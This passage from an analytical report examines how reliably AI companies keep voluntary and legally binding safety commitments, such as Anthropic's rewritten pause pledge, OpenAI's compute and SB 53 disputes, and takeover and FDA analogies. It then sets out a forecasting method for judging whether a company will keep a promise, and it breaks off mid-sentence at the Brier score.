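The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for the Deep Think update. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, Google said it had also run further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from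 the start.

Google's first answer doesn't settle the matter even if it was accurate, because the promise depends on how much performance improves, regardless of the underlying model. Its second answer is a better defense, because if Google ran the extra evaluations before the launch, it may have done everything it promised except let outsiders check. A large gain on abstract puzzles also doesn't prove that a model has become more dangerous, though evaluations are meant to find that out. The case belongs with the disputed ones, as does OpenAI's argument with its critics over which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed.

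#### OpenAI's 20 percent of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that, over the next four years, research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people would get 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far. It set up a team to do the work. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it anything close to 20 percent.

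In August 2024, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. He presented this as the original promise, but it differs in two ways. It covers safety work by any team, which makes it easier to keep. It also seems to apply to all of OpenAI's computing power, not just what the company had in July 2023, which would make it harder to keep. If OpenAI's capacity had grown tenfold, 20 percent of the old amount would be 2 percent of the new.

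The original four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI technically still has time to keep its promise. But the team no longer exists and can't receive the rest of its share, so OpenAI can now keep the promise only by counting other people's work. To check either version of the promise, outsiders would need to know how much computing power the company has and what it uses it for.

### How Anthropic rewrote its pause pledge

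On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. The table compares the May 2025 wording with that of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | "Not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Plans the company expects to carry out whatever others do, plus recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone |
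| Models that could help expert teams develop new biological weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, though not yet defined | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses |
| Delaying a model | Required if the necessary safeguards are not in place | Promised only in certain competitive situations |
| Safety goals | Safeguards required at each threshold | A public "roadmap" of goals that are not "hard commitments" |
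| Reports on risk | Key materials on testing and deployment | A full report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic's new promises to delay depend on its competitors. If it is about to develop an extremely capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it promises to delay as needed to match them. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it promises to make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

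Suppose Anthropic and one competitor are both close to building such a model, and the competitor's safeguards are weak. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it isn't clearly in the lead and not every competitor has contained the risk. This is also when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it made clear in an April update, but forecasters can no longer cite a promise that it will.

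#### The reasons for the change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, blamed pressure from competitors. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued in the policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen".

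Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old policy's design. Its next levels of safeguards would probably have had to protect Anthropic's model weights from foreign governments. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need such protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have it ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years (OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days), or restricting the business so much that the effect would be similar.

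He also argued that a pause by one company would achieve little. Anthropic's experience with biological risk had shown that a company can go a long time without being able to prove that a model is either safe or dangerous. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a large controlled trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused during such a period might seem to be raising a false alarm, and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

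Karnofsky thinks goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. He says he runs five kilometers faster when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record. He also hopes that staff can assess risk more honestly now that a bad result no longer triggers a ruinous pause.

These reasons are consistent with one another, and the one about impossible security goals is supported by a RAND report, cited by Anthropic, that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". But the goals were impossible only for a company that intended to keep developing at full speed. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop if its safeguards weren't ready. It decided it didn't want to stop, as forecasters who focus on incentives would have expected.

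Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading AI company will pause or significantly slow its development on its own because of a policy like this. He has an interest in that conclusion, since it makes Anthropic's decision look less like a retreat. But he helped create these policies and has seen from the inside how a company applies one, so a forecaster should take his view seriously.

### Competitor-contingent clauses at other companies

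In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition is the most demanding, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met that condition.

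The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also backslid.

In December 2025 METR still found conditions for halting both development and deployment in the frameworks of all four companies. Both findings can be right, because a company can add an exception to a pause clause without removing the clause. A forecaster who only checks whether a framework has a pause clause will miss the exception.

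METR credited six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories with both conditions. If we leave out the four that the institute criticized, only G42 and Microsoft remain, and the institute didn't assess either of them. At most two of the sixteen, or 13 percent, would then have a firm promise to stop.

Clauses that depend on what competitors do can also leave every company waiting for the others. Suppose three companies each promise to pause if the other two do. If nobody goes first, no company's condition is met, so all three keep their promises without pausing. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, but no company committed to moving first. The institute points out that these calls depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms they could verify.

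Conditional promises would be worth more if each company said what evidence about its competitors it would accept as meeting the conditions. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell which of the competitive situations it defines applies. Outsiders will usually have even less, so they will rarely be able to say that it has broken one of these promises.

### Grades in the 2026 safety index

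For the same index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Five of the companies also answered a survey. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators within each area. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged those results.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
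|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Small differences between these grades mean little. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text, probably because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of 2.3, the value of a C+. Companies also control much of the evidence, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what they say about themselves.

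Anthropic received the best grade for its framework four months after dropping its most important promise. The reviewers liked its detailed definitions, threat models and plans for outside review, though one thought the company's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The grades therefore measure the quality of a company's policies and practices, not how reliably it keeps its promises. Several companies had expanded their frameworks while weakening their pledges to pause.

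The institute also called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because it found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were at odds with the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This finding is a reason to distrust general reassurances from executives, but it doesn't measure how often companies keep specific promises. Anthropic's promise of ASL-3 safeguards, for example, did predict what the company would do.

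The institute also campaigns, and Axios noted that several of its reviewers share its concerns, both of which may have influenced the scores. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add the safety controls they need. This may explain part of Mistral's low score, but not why the company still hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

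### Whether an open revision breaks a promise

How we score these cases often depends on whether we use a company's first wording or its later one. The table shows both.

| Date | Promise | By the first wording | By the company's later wording or interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | xAI: publish a framework | Missed, with only a partial draft | Met six months late |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: apply ASL-3 safeguards | Unclear, because the standard covered more insiders | Kept |
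| August 2025 | xAI: no model above 50 percent on MASK | Broken | Kept, if coding models are exempt |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: report on sabotage risk | Kept | Kept |
| February 2026 | Google: evaluate models after large gains | Disputed | Kept, if unpublished evaluations count |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | Withdrawn before it applied | No equivalent promise |
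| July 2027 | OpenAI: 20 percent of computing power | Not yet due, but reportedly far behind in 2024 | Impossible to check |

Anthropic's change to its pause pledge caused the fiercest argument. The company says it never reached the point at which it would have had to pause, so it didn't break the pledge the way xAI broke its limit. It announced and explained the change and published the new text, which also satisfies what it agreed to in Seoul. But many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

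Karnofsky defends Anthropic's revisions by arguing that a completely new kind of policy should be expected to change a great deal. He points out that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, because a company that can never admit a mistake will either keep bad rules or avoid making rules at all.

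In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics said they had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to pause. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepted that this was probably partly true, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. Someone else pointed out that he and Anthropic's chief executive stood to gain financially from the company's success.

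A commitment can affect what a company does even if the company can change it at any time, although some critics say that a company making such a commitment hasn't committed itself to anything. Anthropic spent a lot of money and effort on ASL-3 while it was free to rewrite the rule. Dropping a revisable promise can still be embarrassing, which may be enough to protect a relatively inexpensive safeguard, but it wasn't enough to protect a pledge that might have stopped Anthropic's development for years.

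The critics have the stronger case about what outsiders could reasonably expect. Anthropic opened its 2025 policy by describing it as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That sentence did not mention competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, also described the original policy as a commitment to pause. Karnofsky admits that it was easy to think the policy was a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

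The escape clause METR proposed in 2023 was much stricter than an ordinary right to revise. A company using it would have had to exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, then tell its board, its staff and the government that its own development was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too strong, and he preferred an orderly revision to a last-minute one. The orderly revision gave outsiders earlier warning, but it also let Anthropic drop the pledge without declaring an emergency.

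An open revision can therefore be reasonable for the company and still fail anyone who relied on the promise. It is much better than a secret breach because people can change their plans once they know about it, and the more warning they get, the better. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which could mean no warning. Anthropic could keep its freedom to revise and still make its promises more useful by announcing any weaker rule several months in advance and applying the old rule to models already in training.

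## Whether legal force makes commitments more reliable

A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. If a law penalizes the company for breaking its promises, we might expect it to comply more often but promise less. Some regulators already deal with companies that make both binding and non-binding promises, and these regulators' records go back further than any we have for AI.

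### Takeover promises in Britain

In 2009 the American food company Kraft made a hostile bid for the British chocolate maker Cadbury, which had already announced that it would close one of its factories. Kraft said it would keep the factory open, and got some good publicity for it. A week after the offer closed, Kraft said the factory would have to close after all, because Cadbury's plans were too far advanced (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2024). The Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for British companies, accepted that Kraft had honestly believed it could save the factory, but criticized it for making the statement without knowing the details of the closure plan.

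The Takeover Panel tightened its disclosure rules in 2011 but did not separate binding from non-binding promises until 2015. By then, the American drug company Pfizer had offered a set of five-year commitments during its failed approach to AstraZeneca, according to the Panel's *Statements of Intention and Related Matters* (2017).

A bidder that gives a "post-offer undertaking" must keep to it for a fixed period, unless a condition written into it applies. The bidder must report to the Takeover Panel at least once a year, and the Panel can require an independent supervisor. A "post-offer intention statement" only has to describe the bidder's plans accurately and rest on reasonable grounds. If the bidder changes its plans within 12 months, it must consult the Panel and explain the change publicly. Since 2018, the Panel has also required bidders to confirm publicly, at the end of the period,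 whether they did what they said they would.

Every bidder has to state its intentions, but undertakings are optional and few bidders give them. Financier Worldwide's *The emergence of post-offer undertakings under the Takeover Code* (2019) found them in only three deals since 2015: SoftBank's purchase of the chip designer Arm, Melrose's of the engineering company GKN, and Comcast's of the broadcaster Sky. All three attracted a lot of political or public attention and were among the roughly ten takeovers worth more than £5 billion.

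Intention statements have become vague. A banker told Sinclair, who wrote about the rules in 2025 for the accountancy body ICAEW, that the statements were now "rather generic" and "a bit tick-box". In 2024 the Panel warned bidders that it would no longer accept standard wording, or a plan merely to review the business after buying it.

Nobody appears to have published completion rates for either kind of promise, though researchers could count the public confirmations. In its best-known undertaking, SoftBank promised to at least double Arm's British staff, from 1,749 to 3,498, by the autumn of 2021 (City A.M., *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May*). Arm reached just over 3,500 that year. By October 2022 it had cut about 700 British jobs, or 40 percent of those it had added (UKTN, *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank’s 2016 pledge*, 2022).

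Arm cleared the target by a very small margin and shrank once the undertaking had expired, which is roughly what we would see if SoftBank had hired people because it had to. But SoftBank's plan to sell Arm to Nvidia had also collapsed by then, which may explain the cuts just as well. In either case, a forecaster needs to know when a binding promise expires as well as when it falls due.

### Required and voluntary drug studies in the United States

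The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a drug while some questions about it are still open. It can legally require the manufacturer to do certain further studies, called postmarketing requirements. The manufacturer can also agree in writing to do studies that no law requires, called postmarketing commitments.

Drug manufacturers have completed a larger share of their voluntary studies than of those the FDA required. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* covers 316 requirements and 100 voluntary commitments dating from fiscal year 2018. By September 2024, manufacturers had fulfilled 35 percent of the requirements and 69 percent of the commitments. Excluding those the FDA had released them from, for example because a study was no longer feasible, the rates are 44 and 79 percent. Commitments from each of the next five years also had a higher completion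 rate than requirements from the same year.

Many unfinished studies are not due yet, so it helps to look at how many are late. The table covers studies that were still open in September 2024.

| Type of study | Open studies | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Required: testing a drug in children | 620 | 41% |
| Required: investigating a serious safety risk | 885 | 25% |
| Required: confirming the benefit of a drug approved early | 113 | 17% |
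| All required studies | 1,636 | 30% |
| Voluntary studies | 386 | 20% |

Studies in children account for most of the gap. Without them, 23 percent of the required studies are late, which is close to the voluntary figure. The 41 percent figure understates how many are late, because when the FDA extends the deadline for a study in children, it treats the new date as the original one.

These figures don't mean that legal force makes companies less reliable. The FDA chooses which studies to require, and it has the most reason to require those that a manufacturer wouldn't do voluntarily. A manufacturer can turn down a voluntary study that looks too difficult.

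It is hard to say how much easier the voluntary studies are. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* (Wallach, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) examined drugs first approved between 2009 and 2012. New clinical trials, usually the most demanding kind of study, made up 27 of the 89 voluntary commitments whose progress companies had to report (30%) and 110 of the 437 requirements (25%). By that crude measure, the voluntary studies were no easier. But trials vary widely in difficulty, and half of the new voluntary trials in the public registry lasted 1.6 months or less.

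Among the required studies, those that confirm an early approval have the best record. If a manufacturer neglects one of these, the FDA can withdraw the drug, which would usually hurt the manufacturer far more than a fine. Since 2022 the FDA has also been able to require manufacturers to start these studies before approval, so they may have a better record partly because they start earlier.

The FDA also tracks a much simpler legal duty, the yearly report that manufacturers must send on the progress of their studies. Of the 750 reports due in fiscal 2024, 78 percent arrived on time, 9 percent arrived late and 13 percent did not arrive that year. Some companies missed the deadline even though writing a report takes little effort compared with running a clinical trial, so forecasters shouldn't assume that a company will produce a document just because the law requires it.

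### What the AI laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that develop the most powerful models and have revenue above $500 million a year. Each company must publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it. The framework must cover certain subjects, including how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its model weights, but the company sets its own thresholds and safeguards. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

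A company can still weaken its framework under SB 53, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The British rules are stricter in this respect, since a bidder must consult the Panel before it departs from its stated plans.

New York's RAISE Act will likewise require large developers to publish frameworks and adhere to them, according to Davis Polk. It also gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California has no equivalent regulator. Before the act took effect, New York amended it to cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

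The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with a binding law, the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the greatest risks agree to write a framework, give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy, and send it a report on each such model. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risks. A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, has to find another way to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

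| Law | In force | Who checks compliance | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | January 2026 | No routine check; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act | January 2027 | New state office; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU: AI Act, with the Code as one way to comply | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

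The penalties differ greatly for a large company. At its early 2026 revenue rate of $20 billion a year, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Three percent of a year's revenue at that rate would be $600 million. Even if a fine of that size were certain, it would be less than the $2 billion cost of delay in the earlier example.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a safety framework it had published voluntarily. Critics pointed out that a High rating was supposed to trigger safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

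OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". According to Gallagher, the company said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to a model that could also work on its own over long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning, since companies often draft policies badly. But under that reading, OpenAI couldn't reliably tell when the safeguard applied, because it couldn't reliably tell when a model met the second condition. If the policy had been purely voluntary, OpenAI would have made the final decision about what the framework meant. Under SB 53, a court could decide, provided OpenAI was relying on this framework to comply with the law.

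### The complaint about the Astra models

OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. The framework committed the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each kind, OpenAI would place the model in one of three risk tiers, each requiring particular safeguards.

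In September the Midas Project, the watchdog that Gallagher writes for, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, each time without publishing a tier for any of the four risks, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

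OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the framework's highest cybersecurity rating. It said the newer document explained how its existing practices fit particular regulations.

This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, where OpenAI published an assessment under a different heading. It is much weaker for loss of control, which, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. OpenAI could have assigned the tiers privately, but Forlini reports that it had committed to publishing its risk assessments, including the one for loss of control.

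The maximum penalty is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counts separately. Neither amount would matter much to OpenAI, which investors valued at $730 billion in early 2026, but a court judgment that it had broken a safety law might.

We know of no fine or lawsuit under SB 53 so far. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because an attorney general can investigate for a long time before announcing anything.

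### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic supported SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy was then the most demanding framework of any leading developer. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic kept its detailed promises in the voluntary policy, and breaking one of them would not in itself violate the law's requirement that the company follow its compliance framework.

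Anthropic explained that the Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what it considers best practice, which may exceed or differ from what regulators require. This reasoning has some merit, because a company that tries new safety rules will get some of them wrong, and it has less reason to experiment if each mistake could lead to a lawsuit. But the arrangement still legally guarantees outsiders very little.

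Anthropic could have dropped its pause pledge even if it had used one document as both its voluntary policy and its SB 53 framework. SB 53 lets a company drop a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons, and Anthropic published both anyway. Keeping the documents separate matters more for the promises that remain in the voluntary policy, because the state can't penalize Anthropic under SB 53 merely for breaking them.

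### Better compliance or smaller promises

Penalties could improve compliance but also lead companies to promise less. Suppose a company promises ten safety measures and carries out six. A new law makes its promises binding, so it cuts the list to four of those six and carries out all four. Its compliance rate rises from 60 to 100 percent, but it may now be doing less for safety than before. If it continues the other two measures without promising them, safety is unchanged, but outsiders can no longer count on those two. In both cases, the law would look successful if judged only by the compliance rate.

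So far, the evidence that legal force makes companies promise less is better than the evidence that it makes their commitments more reliable. British bidders could give binding undertakings in any deal but almost never do. Anthropic put its weaker promises in the legally enforceable document. These choices are easy to observe, and companies and their advisers have an obvious reason to make them.

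OpenAI is a partial exception, because regulation seems to have led it to promise more. Its legal framework covers loss of control, which its voluntary one reportedly doesn't. The European rules may be the reason, since the four risks in the legal framework are the same four that the EU Code lists for signatories to assess. However, OpenAI's critics say it hasn't kept its promise on loss of control.

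The evidence that penalties improve compliance is thinner. SoftBank met its target for Arm, and drug manufacturers are late least often where the FDA can withdraw the product. Neither case has a good comparison group, and in both the regulator could do much more than impose a small fine. SB 53 has provided little evidence so far, because its penalties are tiny for the largest developers and we know of none that California has imposed.

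Lawmakers could make it harder for companies to retreat to smaller promises by requiring particular safeguards. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is better without such requirements, because AI is changing too fast for legislators to know which safeguards are best. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't think companies should write their own either. She notes that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is so easy to follow. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire could reach the same finding, depending on which document each auditor checks the company against.

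SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and most of the public allegations come from one watchdog and concern one company, which is far too little evidence to estimate how often companies comply. We can learn more by comparing what a company promises in its binding framework with what it promises voluntarily, and by tracking how both change as New York's law and the EU's much larger fines take effect. OpenAI's missing risk tiers are a small test of the two predictions. OpenAI should start publishing the tiers if legal pressure improves compliance, but it is more likely to remove them from its framework if that pressure mainly makes companies cautious.

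## Forecasting whether an AI company will keep a commitment

A regulator or journalist may need a probability for one company and one promise long before there are enough cases for a reliable rate. Correcting a stated plan requires past outcomes, and AI companies have produced few. Estimating from incentives requires costs that outsiders mostly have to guess. A forecaster can use both methods by taking these steps:

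1. Write a question that a stranger could settle.
2. Take a starting rate from similar promises.
3. Adjust it for the ways this promise differs from those.
4. Make a separate estimate from the company's incentives, and average the two.
5. Allow for the chance that the company rewrites the promise before it applies.
6. Record the forecast with its date, and score it later.

Researchers have tested some of these steps on consumers and on companies in other industries, but no one has tested the whole procedure. A forecaster who follows it will at least have written down assumptions that others can dispute.

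### Writing a question that someone can settle

The question "Will Meta hire an external auditor by 31 December?" is ambiguous because the commitment has been worded in two slightly different ways. The companies promised to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord they had signed in September calls for an independent "auditor or evaluator", as Mascellino reported, to assess whether the company's own controls are working. A research group that tests Meta's models but doesn't examine its controls might satisfy the White House wording but not the accord.

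A better question would be, "Will Meta, its auditor or the US government say publicly by 31 January 2027 that, by 31 December 2026, Meta had signed a contract with a named outside organization to assess Meta's controls on frontier models?"

This version has one date for the act and a later one for the evidence, and it treats silence as a no. It also keeps the original deadline even if the White House later moves it. But it will count Meta as a failure if Meta hires an auditor and keeps the name private, so the forecast has to allow for that:

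chance of a yes = chance the company complies × chance that outsiders find out if it does

If Meta has a 90 percent chance of complying, and a 75 percent chance of naming its auditor if it complies, a question that requires both has a 68 percent chance of resolving yes. Someone who reads that as the chance of compliance will think Meta is less likely to comply than the forecaster does. Asking a second question that accepts an unnamed auditor, and publishing both forecasts, helps prevent this misreading.

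### Choosing a starting rate

Forecasters should choose reference classes before they calculate any rates, so they aren't tempted to pick the class that gives the answer they expect. Three classes seem reasonable for the auditor promise.

At most nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories published a usable safety framework on time, which is 56 percent. All six companies that made the auditor promise had published a framework by December 2025, though not all on time. A rate of 100 percent from six cases would be far too confident, so we can use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

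(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2) = (6 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2) = 88 percent

The third class is the cage-free egg pledges that had fallen due, of which companies fulfilled about 90 percent.

The average of the three is 78 percent, but this figure is imprecise, partly because five of the six companies are also among the sixteen, so the first two classes share evidence. The range from 56 to 90 percent better reflects our uncertainty, and a forecaster should return to it to check how much the answer depends on the starting rate.

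### Adjusting for the promise and the company

The table lists indicators that could move a forecast away from its starting rate, with the best evidence for each.

| Indicator | Compliance is more likely when | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Keeping the promise costs little | Observed among AI companies | Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards but dropped its pause pledge |
| Horizon | The promise falls due soon | Tested on consumers | Intentions predict purchases better over short periods |
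| Novelty | The company already does something similar | Tested on consumers | People follow through less on plans to buy really new products |
| Specificity | Unclear | Tested on consumers | Plans for a particular brand or model correlate better with purchases |
| Outside checks | Outsiders can see whether the company has acted | Tested on companies | Share buybacks became more complete after a disclosure rule |
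| Company's record | It has done similar things before | Tested on companies | A wholesaler's past orders predicted later ones far better than its customers' stated intentions did |
| Exit clauses | The text has no exception for rivals' behavior | Observed among AI companies | Several developers added exceptions or withdrew pause pledges |
| Staff and budget | Someone has the job and the money | Only plausible | None on whether companies comply |
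| Who approved it | The chief executive agreed to the details | Only plausible | Expert judgment about surveys |

A test on consumers supports a claim about AI companies only by analogy, and the tests on companies aren't experiments.

Specificity doesn't clearly make a commitment more or less likely to be kept, because a detailed promise gives a company more ways to fail. But once a forecaster has other evidence about what the company will do, specificity should make them more willing to forecast a probability above or below the average rate at which commitments are kept.

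Adjustments are easiest to make in odds, which are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. A 78 percent chance corresponds to odds of about 3.5. If a feature of the promise makes compliance somewhat more likely, we might multiply the odds by 1.5, which gives 5.3, or 84 percent. Working in odds keeps the answer between 0 and 100 percent however many adjustments we make.

The consumer research gives a rough idea of how large an adjustment should be. In Alexander's panel, people followed through on about 32.5 percent of plans to get the least novel product and 16 percent of plans to get the most novel, using the midpoints of the estimated ranges. The odds of follow-through were therefore about .48 for the least novel product and .19 for the most novel, a difference of a factor of about 2.5. A forecaster could treat a factor of 1.5 as a small adjustment to the odds and 2.5 as a large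 one, and require a specific reason for anything larger. These sizes are a judgment and were not measured on AI companies.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A promise to pause is expensive to keep and unfamiliar, and the pause itself is usually years away. If we start with a 50 percent chance that the company keeps its promise, which is odds of 1, and divide the odds by 2.5 for each of these three features, they fall to 0.064, or a chance of about 6 percent. But an unfamiliar promise may fail mainly because it turns out to be expensive, and a distant one mainly because the company has time to discover the expense. If all three features reflect the same obstacle, we should divide only once, which gives 29 percent.

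Facts about companies overlap in the same way. The members of the Frontier Model Forum were mostly the first to sign the White House commitments. They also scored highest on those commitments, and some lead the Future of Life Institute's rankings. A forecaster who raises OpenAI's chances for each of these facts has probably counted several times that it is a large developer with many safety staff.

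The starting rate can also already reflect a factor that the forecaster plans to adjust for. Campaigners could see whether a restaurant had switched its eggs, so the cage-free rate already includes the effect of outside scrutiny. A forecaster who starts from that rate shouldn't raise the estimate much just because journalists can ask an AI company about auditors.

To guard against overconfidence, a forecaster can make at most one adjustment each for the promise, how easily outsiders can check it, and the company. This will sometimes ignore useful evidence, but with so few past cases, overconfidence is probably the bigger danger.

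### Adding an estimate from incentives

Forecasters should make the second estimate without looking at the first. In the invented example used earlier, hiring an external auditor cost $5 million, and breaking the promise to hire one cost about $20.5 million in reputation and expected penalties. The company would keep its promise unless we had underestimated the cost of the auditor or overestimated the loss of reputation by a factor of four. A forecaster who thinks an error that large is unlikely might put the chance of compliance at 95 percent.

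Armstrong and colleagues recommend weighting forecasting methods equally unless there is a strong case for doing otherwise. They expect combining forecasts to help most when the methods differ and use different data, as an estimate from past promises and an estimate from costs do. But all the methods they combined in their own test used the same surveys to forecast sales, so the test doesn't show how well this combination would work.

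When none of a company's past promises required a comparable sacrifice, there is a strong case for giving the estimate from incentives more weight than the estimate from its track record. A record of keeping easy promises is weak evidence of whether the company will accept a delay that costs it $2 billion.

### Allowing for a rewrite

Safety frameworks often last for years before their main conditions apply, and a company can change the text in the meantime. The chance that it keeps its original promise has two parts:

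chance of keeping it = chance the wording survives until it applies × chance the company complies if it does

Suppose a company has a 75 percent chance of leaving a pledge unchanged in any given year. The pledge then has a 42 percent chance (.75³) of lasting three years. If the company has a 60 percent chance of complying with a pledge that is still in place, the chance that it keeps one that first applies in three years is .42 × .60, or 25 percent. A forecaster who ignored the chance of the pledge changing before then would forecast 60 percent.

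A commitment counts as surviving a revision if the revision keeps or strengthens the part the forecast is about. Correcting a typo in a pledge to pause doesn't end the pledge, but adding an exception for rivals' releases does if the forecast is about such a release.

Whether a company leaves a commitment's text in place is related to whether it complies. The companies least willing to comply have the most reason to rewrite the text first, so those that leave it unchanged should comply more often than average. But a company may see no need to rewrite a commitment until keeping it is about to become burdensome, so two years without a change are only modest evidence that the text will survive when that happens.

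The formula also assumes that the promise will apply at some point. If a model may never reach the threshold, it is best to forecast separately whether one will, and to cancel the question about compliance if none does. Otherwise a company would appear to have kept a promise it never had to act on.

### Scoring the forecast

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier published a score for weather forecasts in 1950 that works equally well for promises. In its common form for yes/no questions, it is:

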